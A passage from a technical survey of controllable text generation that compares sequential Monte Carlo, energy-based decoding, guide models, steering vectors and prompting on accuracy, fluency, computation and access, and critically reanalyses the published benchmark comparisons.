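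1. **Extend.** The model adds one token to each particle, under the mask.
2. **Reweight.** The software updates each particle's weight,

$$w\leftarrow w\cdot Z_t\cdot\frac{\phi(x_{\le t})}{\phi(x_{<t})}$$

where $\phi$ is the score from the slower check.

3. **Resample.** If a few particles hold most of the weight, the software draws a new set of the same size in proportion to the weights. It copies heavy particles, drops light ones and makes the weights equal again.

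The factor $Z_t$ corrects the distortion from masking. Suppose nine of ten particles begin with A and one with B, and the mask then removes 99% of the probability after A and none after B. The nine particles each have a weight of 0.01, and the tenth has a weight of 1. Particles beginning with A hold 0.09 of the total weight of 1.09, or 8%, which is the correct share. After resampling, most particles will be copies of the one beginning with B, but they can still continue differently. The correction fails if no particle begins with B, which happens with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Using more particles makes this less likely.

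Over the full text, the scores for partial texts cancel because each $\phi(x_{\le t})$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, leaving only the final score. If the check is a sentiment classifier that rates "The soup was awful" too low, good reviews with that opening can still appear in the results if there are enough particles. With only ten particles, resampling may drop all of these reviews before their scores recover.

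Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles on four formal tasks. The models were versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 with 8 billion weights, or 70 billion for data science. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure resemblance to drugs:

| Task | Slower check | Plain model | Mask only | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal | Simulate the plan | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
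| Designing molecules | Check the partial molecule | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code | Run the code on a test case | 0.213 | – | 0.407 |
| Database queries | Match columns to tables | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

The data-science task had no mask because the model already wrote grammatical code. The slower checks produced most of the gains on the first three tasks. Correcting for $Z_t$ brought modest improvements, which suggests that masking distorted these formal texts less than one might expect from the binary example. Resampling made the method much more efficient, since five particles with resampling did at least as well as fifty without it on three of the four tasks.

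The slower checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Running the model on ten particles takes roughly ten times the computation of a single text, although the software can process them in one batch. The developer also needs a check that gives useful scores before the text is finished. That can mean waiting until the end of each line for code, and the end of a sentence would be a natural point to check tone.

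### Optimising a whole text

Sequential Monte Carlo can drop a partial text but cannot revise it. Energy-based methods start from a score for the whole text, called its energy, and lower it by changing many positions together. With one attribute, the energy can be

$$E(x)=-\ln p(x)-\lambda\ln p(a\mid x)$$

Good texts have low energy $E(x)$. Sampling texts in proportion to $e^{-E(x)}$ gives $p(x)\,p(a\mid x)^{\lambda}$, which for $\lambda=1$ is the target distribution from Bayes' rule. A developer can add further terms to the energy, such as one that lowers it for texts containing required keywords.

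Gradients can show how to lower the energy, but words do not change in small steps. COLD, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore represents each position by a vector $y_t$ with one score per vocabulary token. A position can then be a blend, such as 60% "delicious" and 40% "fine". The method repeatedly updates all positions at once:

$$y\leftarrow y-\eta\,\nabla E(y)+\text{noise}$$

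Here $\eta$ is the step size. The noise lets the method sample different texts instead of always converging to the nearest minimum. At the end, the method converts the blends into words from left to right, picking at each position the highest-scoring token among those with high probability under the language model.

Because all positions change together, later words can influence earlier ones. Suppose a story begins with "The soup was awful" and must end with "We left a huge tip." COLD can look for a middle that fits both, while a model that writes from left to right can't take the ending into account unless the prompt includes it. COLD's weak point is the final conversion from blends to words, which can make the text less fluent or remove the attribute even when the blends had low energy.

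BOLT, which Liu, Khalifa and Wang introduced in 2023, keeps the usual left-to-right generation and optimises biases on the logits:

1. The model writes a complete text, adding a bias vector $b_t$ to the logits at each position $t$.
2. The software computes the energy of the finished text.
3. A backward pass shows how each bias should change to lower the energy. The choice of a word has no gradient, so this pass treats it as if it were smooth.
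4. The software adjusts the biases, and the model writes the text again.

BOLT finds a separate bias to add to the logits at each position of the text it is writing, guided by an energy that covers the whole text. Steering at the last layer also adds a bias to the logits, but it uses the same one at every position and in every text. BOLT still draws each word from the language model's own logits for the words before it, so it doesn't need COLD's step of converting blends into words.

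BOLT acts at decoding. Lorandi and Belz class it as a hybrid method and list a version for GPT-2 Large that controls sentiment or keywords. COLD needs a forward and a backward pass over the whole text for each update, and BOLT must also regenerate the text token by token. Neither method can guarantee that a hard constraint is met, because a high energy makes a text that breaks the constraint unlikely but not impossible.

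## Cost, access and results on the same tests

Control methods with similar accuracy can differ more than a hundredfold in the computation they require, and many need access that a company selling a language model may not offer. The table lists what each method requires beyond ordinary generation. In the table, "pass" means one forward pass of the full model for one new token, unless the entry names a smaller model.

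| Method | One-off preparation | Extra passes per token | Extra memory | Access during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction of $S$ tokens | Writing and testing it | None | $S$ cache positions | Text |
| Learned prefix of $m$ vectors | Training through the frozen model | None | $m$ cache positions | Input vectors or cache |
| Steering vector | Forward passes on example texts | None | One vector per steered layer | Hidden states |
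| PPLM with $k$ updates | Word list or small classifier | At least $k$ forward and $k$ backward | Intermediate results for the gradients | Hidden states and gradients |
| FUDGE | Training a classifier on unfinished texts | 200 runs of a small classifier | The classifier | Logits |
| GeDi | Training one guide model | Two of the guide model | Guide model and its two caches | Logits |
| DExperts | Fine-tuning two guide models | One of each guide model | Both models and their caches | Logits |
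| Classifier-free guidance | None | One | A second cache | Logits |
| Constraint mask | Compiling the grammar | None | Under a megabyte to over a gigabyte | Logits, or a schema option |
| Best of $n$ texts | Choosing or training a judge | $n-1$ | Up to $n-1$ caches, and the judge | Text |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with $n$ particles | Writing a check | $n-1$ | Up to $n-1$ caches | Logits |
| BOLT with $k$ rewrites | Training an attribute model | About $k$ forward and $k$ backward | Attribute model and intermediate results | Logits and gradients |

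Preparing a control method can require more access to the model than generating text with that method. For example, training a learned prefix requires gradients through the model, and computing a steering vector requires the model's hidden states.

### How the costs arise

The entry for PPLM comes from counting the passes in its algorithm. The ordinary forward pass supplies the score for the first update, each of the other $k-1$ updates needs a new forward pass, and one more produces the final probabilities, for a total of $k+1$ forward and $k$ backward passes. A backward pass that computes no gradients for the weights takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because it multiplies by each weight matrix once. Three updates, the original setting for topics, therefore take about seven times the computation of plain generation. Ten updates, the setting for sentiment, take at least 21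 times as much as plain generation. The sentiment classifier also uses a hidden state for the next token, which adds a forward pass to each update.

Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same type of GPU while GPT-2 Large wrote texts of up to 20 tokens:

| Method | Seconds per text | Relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 Large | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, two small guides | 0.186 | 2.0 |
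| DExperts, two medium guides | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, two large guides | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

The time DExperts takes depends more on the number of layers than on the number of weights. Two models the size of GPT-2 Small together have a third as many weights as GPT-2 Large but two thirds as many layers, and adding them doubled the time. A GPU has to compute layers one after another, and a narrow layer takes nearly as long as a wide one when there is little text to process.

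PPLM took 270 times as long as the plain model, a factor far larger than its number of passes. Part of the difference probably comes from batching (generating several texts at once). The plain model took only 0.005 seconds per token in this test, whereas Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds for GPT-2 XL, which is about twice as large. In their test, PPLM took 52 times as long as the plain model.

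Batching helps because a GPU generating a single text spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for a second text with little extra time. Classifier-free guidance benefits because both of its runs use the same model, as does GeDi, which runs one guide model twice. The expert and anti-expert in DExperts have different weights, so the GPU has to read both sets. The benefit shrinks on a busy server, where other users' texts already fill the batch.

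Bao and colleagues calculated how much computation a written instruction adds, using a 100-token steering prompt placed before a 20-token request to Llama 2 7B. The prompt accounts for 84% of the computation needed to read the input, but attending to it adds only 0.41% to the computation for each new token. Over a 128-token reply, the prompt adds as much computation as processing about 100 more tokens, compared with 148 for the request and reply themselves. Nearly all of this extra computation disappears if the server keeps the prompt's keys and values and reuses them for later requests.

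The cached prompt still takes up memory. For each token, the model stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each in all 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or about 52 megabytes for the 100 tokens. A steering vector for one layer takes 8 kilobytes, and adding it increases the computation per token by about 0.00003%.

Adding a fixed vector barely slows generation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Llama 3.3 70B took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering. The four conditions differed by at most 0.67 milliseconds, and the unsteered model wasn't the fastest. The model generated one text at a time in this test. When users in a batch want different attributes, the software has to add a different vector for each text.

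More elaborate steering measurably slows generation. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Steering with a sparse autoencoder took 1.05 to 1.51 times as long as plain generation, while steering with a plain vector took at most 1.03 times as long. The relative slowdown from the autoencoder was largest where each step of the model was fast. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces a method that computes a new change for every token by running a network equivalent to one extra transformer layer several times. Its developers expect the method, even after optimisation, to slow generation by 25–30% on a model with 2 billion weights and by 18–22% on one with 9 billion.

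Preparation time varies just as widely. Liu and colleagues needed about three minutes on one GPU to fine-tune each of their large sentiment experts on nearly 5,000 reviews, but more than 14 hours for a non-toxic expert on 1.4 million comments. Prompts can take time to prepare too. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept, and measurements of generation time don't include that step.

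### What a commercial interface allows

Written instructions, including system prompts, and best-of-n reranking work through a service that accepts only text. Some providers also enforce a schema by running the constraint mask themselves, so the user needs no access to the logits or weights. Lee and colleagues' tests of enforced formats included GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model.

Some interfaces have offered a logit bias, a fixed number that the provider adds to the logits of chosen tokens. This amounts to steering at the last layer. The bias can make "awful" rare or ban it, but it can't enforce a format such as JSON, because the permitted tokens change at every step. A user could request one token at a time and set a new bias for each request. For a 200-token review after a 100-token prompt, the model would process about 40,000 input tokens instead of 100, unless the provider reused its cache.

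Reweighting with an outside model also requires the original model's token probabilities. In 2021, OpenAI's interface supplied enough of them for Liu and colleagues to apply DExperts to GPT-3. Providers can change this access from one model to the next, and the method doesn't work without the probabilities. Steering vectors, learned prefixes and PPLM require a model that the developer can run, unless the provider builds them into its service.

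### Twelve systems compared

Lorandi and Belz ran 12 systems on the same openings and scored the texts with the same classifiers. They searched for papers in September 2023 and found 44 on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, of which only 10 came with code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others', then added two older systems and two chatbots, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

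The openings came from four datasets: 35 from the PPLM experiments, 5,000 neutral ones from web pages, 1,571 from a set of short stories, and 625 image captions and similar sentences. With two sentiments and three random seeds, each system generated 43,386 texts. The averages weight each dataset by its size, so the web openings account for 69% of the weight.

Control accuracy is the average of three classifiers' results for each attribute. The fluency column gives SLOR (higher is better). The variety column gives the share of distinct three-word sequences in the sentiment tests, except for CTRL, where the figure comes from the topic test.

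| System | Control point | Sentiment | Topic | Fluency | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Input | 92.6% | 84.3% | 12.0 | 69% |
| DisCup | Input | 91.5% | – | 11.4 | 83% |
| GeDi | Decoding | 91.2% | 84.0% | 11.5 | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | Input | 90.7% | 55.6% | 12.9 | 61% |
| Llama 2 70B, with two examples | Input | 82.1% | 51.1% | 12.6 | 68% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | Input | 79.8% | 45.9% | 12.7 | 63% |
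| PPLM | Hidden states | 73.8% | 72.1% | 12.9 | 62% |
| Falcon 40B, with two examples | Input | 65.8% | 39.0% | 11.6 | 68% |
| BOLT | Decoding | 63.6% | – | 13.2 | 73% |
| CAT-PAW | Decoding | 61.1% | 62.0% | 10.7 | 65% |
| DExperts | Decoding | 50.4% | – | 11.9 | 81% |
| CTRL | Input | – | 40.6% | 15.0 | 9% |

CAT-PAW reweights tokens more strongly at some positions than at others. Lorandi and Belz class CAT-PAW and PPLM as methods that change the output probabilities. CAT-PAW's settings include gradient updates like PPLM's, so if methods are grouped by where they apply control, it may belong with PPLM under hidden states. None of the 12 systems uses a steering vector.

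The top four systems on sentiment are within two points of each other, and their order depends on which of three classifiers is used. GeDi ranks first on two of them, with 95.0% and 97.6%, while Prior CTG scores 92.8% on both. On the third, which came from Prior CTG's developers, GeDi scores only 81.0% and Prior CTG 92.3%. This classifier had a recall of 73% in a check on labelled reviews, which suggests that it missed many positive texts, and GeDi's lower scores were on positive targets. Under a majority vote of the three classifiers, GeDi leads by 97.4% to 92.4%.

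The specialised systems did much better than the chatbots on topics, but their set-ups differed in ways that affect the comparison. The classifiers learned topics from AG News, a collection of news articles that also supplied Prior CTG's training texts. PPLM and CAT-PAW generated text only about science and technology, the easiest of the four topics for every system. CTRL had no code for world news and used its fitness code for sport.

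Adding examples to the prompt lowered the accuracy of both chatbots, and Lorandi and Belz conclude that examples do not help. But their examples were unsuitable. For most openings, the "positive" example was a plain sentence about geological activity on the moon, and the "negative" one described the size of a test sail. A model that learned from these would write neutral text for both sentiments.

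For keywords, each text had to include four given words, such as "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield":

| System | At least one keyword | All four keywords | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% | 288.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 89.8% | 27.6% | 2.01 |
| Falcon 40B, with two examples | 77.1% | 27.0% | 3.13 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 63.6% | 28.8% | 1.46 |
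| Llama 2 70B, with two examples | 62.5% | 17.7% | 2.38 |

C BART, a model fine-tuned for this task, starts from the keywords and inserts or replaces words around them. Its control was perfect, but its text was less natural than Llama's, with a SLOR of 9.7 against 13.2. BOLT was so slow that it ran on only the 35 PPLM openings.

A program can check exactly whether a text contains the keywords, so a developer could rerun Llama until one does. If every attempt had a 27.6% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one suitable text 96% of the time and take about 20 seconds, a fourteenth of the time BOLT needed for one text. Some keywords fit an opening badly and would need more attempts.

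### Sentiment and topic together

When a system controls two attributes, papers often report the average of the two accuracies. A system that always gets the sentiment right and never the topic would then score 50%, although none of its texts meets the request. Lorandi and Belz therefore counted the texts that had both:

| System | Both | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 53.9% | 85.5% | 64.9% |
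| PPLM | 51.9% | 59.7% | 86.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 48.4% | 87.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, with two examples | 39.3% | 77.5% | 48.7% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 29.3% | 67.9% | 40.7% |
| Falcon 40B, with two examples | 24.6% | 63.7% | 37.9% |
| Multi CTG | 12.5% | 50.1% | 24.9% |

These figures use the majority vote. Prior CTG performs best, although the study describes PPLM as the best in its body text. For most systems, the share of texts with both attributes is close to the product of the two separate accuracies, which is the share expected if the two kinds of error were independent. For Llama, that product is 48.8%.

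Prior CTG lost a good deal of accuracy when it had to control both attributes. It had reached 92.4% on sentiment alone and 82.7% on topic alone by the same majority vote. Llama had reached 89.1% and 56.0%, so the second attribute barely affected it. Labroo and colleagues found more interference in smaller models. In their test on descriptions of structured data, the correlation for humour in an 11-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.73 to 0.17 when persuasiveness varied at random. Their test used different models and asked for five degrees of each attribute, which is harder than choosing between positive and negative.

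### Fluency, time and memory

The fluency scores partly reflect how each system picks its tokens. PPLM drew only from the ten most probable tokens at each step, which makes text more predictable and raises SLOR. CTRL had the highest SLOR, but only 9% of its three-word sequences were distinct, so its text was very repetitive.

Falcon's average perplexity with only an instruction was 1,911, compared with 17 for BOLT, although their SLOR scores were only half a point apart. A few texts with extremely high perplexity may dominate such an average. Without the two chatbots, perplexity and SLOR ranked the systems in almost the same order on sentiment.

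Seconds per text are hard to compare because the systems wrote texts of different lengths:

| System | Seconds per text | Length limit in tokens | Memory for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 0.19 | 20 | 9.2 GB |
| Prior CTG | 0.35 | 50 | 6.6 GB |
| DisCup | 0.50 | 20 | 5.0 GB |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 1.37 | 100 | 83.6 GB |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 1.91 | 100 | 137.9 GB |
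| GeDi | 2.84 | 100 | 9.4 GB |
| CAT-PAW | 14.69 | 50 | 3.0 GB |
| BOLT | 22.80 | 50 | 3.7 GB |
| PPLM | 37.42 | 50 | 1.5 GB |

The times are for controlling sentiment. PPLM took about a hundred times as long as Prior CTG for texts with the same length limit, even though both use GPT-2 Medium. The chatbots ran on a different type of GPU from the other systems, so their times are less comparable.

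In the chatbots' rows, the models themselves take up nearly all the memory, because an instruction adds only cache entries. A developer who already runs a model with 70 billion weights needs almost no extra memory for prompting, while DExperts would add two more models. GeDi's figure includes guide models for both sentiment and topic, so controlling sentiment alone would take 7.9 GB.

### Why the results differ from the original papers

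For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with published ones on the same openings:

| System and attribute | Original paper | New run |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
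| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.31 and not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz see this as a sign that published results may misrepresent what the systems can do.

The largest gap almost certainly comes from the strength setting for DExperts, which the appendix lists as $\alpha=0$ for the new run instead of the original 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. At zero the guide models have no effect, and the system is plain GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues selected these openings because the plain model continues them positively about half the time, so 50.5% is the expected result without control. The fluency and variety scores for DExperts are also those of uncontrolled text.

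Without DExperts, the correlation rises to about 0.74, just short of the usual threshold for significance with seven pairs. The seven new results average 80.3%, slightly above the original average of 78.8%. The remaining data therefore don't show that the original papers generally overstated their results, though the results for individual systems still changed by up to 27 points.

The other suspicious result is from Multi CTG, which combines learned representations of several attributes into one prefix. Its accuracies were 50.1% on sentiment, 24.9% on topic and 12.5% on both together, almost exactly what random guessing would give for two sentiments, four topics and their eight combinations. The same system reached 84.9% on sentiment and 84.5% on topic, while also avoiding toxic text, in an earlier test that Lorandi and Belz (2024) reported in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of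 a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*. In the later run, the system probably wasn't given the wanted attributes, or its texts were compared with the wrong ones.

The 2024 test also helps to explain the drop for Prior CTG. With the developers' own classifiers, Prior CTG scored 99.3% on sentiment and 98.2% on topic, within half a point of the published figures. The original results were reproducible, so the lower scores in the later study must come from the different classifiers or other changes in the set-up.

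The timings suggest a smaller error in how Lorandi and Belz reported PPLM's settings. Their appendix lists three updates for sentiment and ten for topics, the reverse of the original method, but sentiment took 3.2 times as long as topics. They probably ran the original settings and swapped the two numbers in the appendix.

The tables also don't fully support their conclusion that specialised systems consistently outperform chatbots. On sentiment, Llama given only an instruction beat PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW and was within two points of the best system. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and most of the specialised systems control versions of GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence of how either approach works on current models. The study measured control only with classifiers, and no people read the texts.

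### Graded sentiment on newer models

Masoudian and colleagues also tested prompting and fine-tuning in the sentence-replacement test where steering gave poor control over degrees of sentiment. They used stories and reviews, and newer models than the 12-system study did.

SenseShift fine-tunes an encoder, a type of model that reads the words on both sides of a gap. In the training data, a label before each sentence gives its sentiment on a 21-point scale, in steps of 0.1. During generation, the model reads the new label and fills the gap one token at a time. The labels work like CTRL's control codes, but they apply to single sentences and form a numerical scale.

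The table shows results on stories. The error is the average distance between requested and measured sentiment, and the last column is the share of sentences that were correctly positive, neutral or negative:

| System | Method | Error | Correlation | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 0.56 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Steering | 0.56 | 0.18 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning on instructions | 0.43 | 0.44 | 49% |
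| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning with sentiment labels | 0.21 | 0.74 | 75% |
| SenseShift, 0.4 billion weights | Fine-tuning with sentiment labels | 0.20 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 0.39 | 0.65 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompting | 0.44 | 0.53 | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | Prompting | 0.32 | 0.76 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompting | 0.30 | 0.79 | 66% |

The four rows for Gemma 2 2B compare methods on the same model. Prompting and steering barely worked, while fine-tuning with labels worked well. If the targets are spread evenly between −1 and 1, both prompting and steering did worse than a system that always writes a neutral sentence, which would have an average error of 0.5. Prompting improved greatly with larger models, and gpt-oss-120b matched SenseShift's correlation without any training for the task. The steered models were all small, so it is unclear whether steering would improve similarly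 with size.

The scoring favours the fine-tuned systems because VADER, the word-based program that scored every system's output, had also labelled their training sentences. These systems could learn what kind of sentence VADER scores at 0.6, while a prompted model had to infer what the number meant. This affects the correlation less than it affects the error, because a model can put sentences in the right order without matching VADER's exact scale.

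SenseShift's advantage over its closest rival, Gemma 2 2B with sentiment labels, was much smaller when people judged the texts. Eight people compared the two systems on 100 texts. They preferred SenseShift's sentiment in 31.0% of comparisons and Gemma's in 28.3%, and found both or neither satisfactory in the rest. They did not compare SenseShift with the large prompted models.

Some results for the fine-tuned systems depend on the training data. SenseShift got the category right for 85% of review sentences when trained on stories but only 69% when trained on reviews. Gemma with labels showed the same pattern. The story collection has 4.4 million texts and the review collection about 250,000, so the amount of data may have mattered more than its subject. Only 0.3% of the stories counted as negative overall, which may be why the fine-tuned systems did worst on strongly negative targets.

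The steering results also probably contain a copying error. On reviews, a model with 28 million weights and a Llama model with 3 billion have identical values for all five measures of the new sentences.

SenseShift has far fewer weights than competing models but doesn't necessarily need less computation. Its encoder attends in both directions, so filling in one token changes the hidden states of every other token, and the software can't reuse a key-value cache. For a story of 200 tokens and a new sentence of 14, it has to process 14 × 200 = 2,800 tokens, compared with about 214 for Gemma. Even with one fifth of the weights, SenseShift needs more than twice the computation, and keeping several candidate sentences at once multiplies this.

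### Combining control points

Lorandi and Belz combined control at the input with control in the hidden states when they tested PPLM, although none of these comparisons was designed to test methods at different control points together. They put the name of the desired attribute before each prompt, as in "positive: The soup was", and removed it from the output. PPLM's score therefore includes any effect the label had on GPT-2, and no run used the label or PPLM's hidden-state updates alone.

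The clearest evidence for combining an instruction with steering comes from Heyman and Vandeputte's test of formatting instructions, in which the combination beat the prompt alone on every model. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) also uses steering to strengthen instructions, but can make several attempts at a decoding step. Its method, DIRECTER, ranks the model's layers once before generation starts, which delays the first token but matters less in a long reply. Each further attempt at a token requires more computation.

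An instruction, a steering vector and a constraint mask each add little computation, so a developer can combine all three and use about as much as ordinary generation does. Best-of-n reranking multiplies the computation of whatever method produces the texts, because that method has to generate n candidates.

Suppose 20% of a model's texts have the wanted attribute. Reranking then requires 14 texts for a 95% chance that at least one has it. If a control method raises the share to 60%, four texts are enough. With a steering vector, those four take about as much computation as four ordinary texts, less than a third of what reranking requires. With DExperts and two full-size guide models, they take as much as 12 ordinary texts, so the saving is small. With PPLM at ten updates per token, they take as much as 84 or more, so generating 14 uncontrolled texts would take much less computation.

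Methods can also interfere with each other. DExperts keeps only the large model's most probable tokens, while a constraint mask permits only tokens that fit the format. If the format requires a closing bracket and the bracket is not among the probable tokens, no token passes both filters. Applying the mask first avoids this, because the software then chooses the most probable tokens from the permitted ones.

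A combination can also satisfy one part of a request while sacrificing another. Liu and colleagues tried DExperts on rewriting. The base model received the original sentence, while the guide models received only the new text. The original sentence was meant to preserve the content while the guides changed the tone. In one complaint, a customer praised a restaurant's food but called its staff horrible and rude. The positive version was "A very nice restaurant", which has the right sentiment but mentions neither the food nor the staff.
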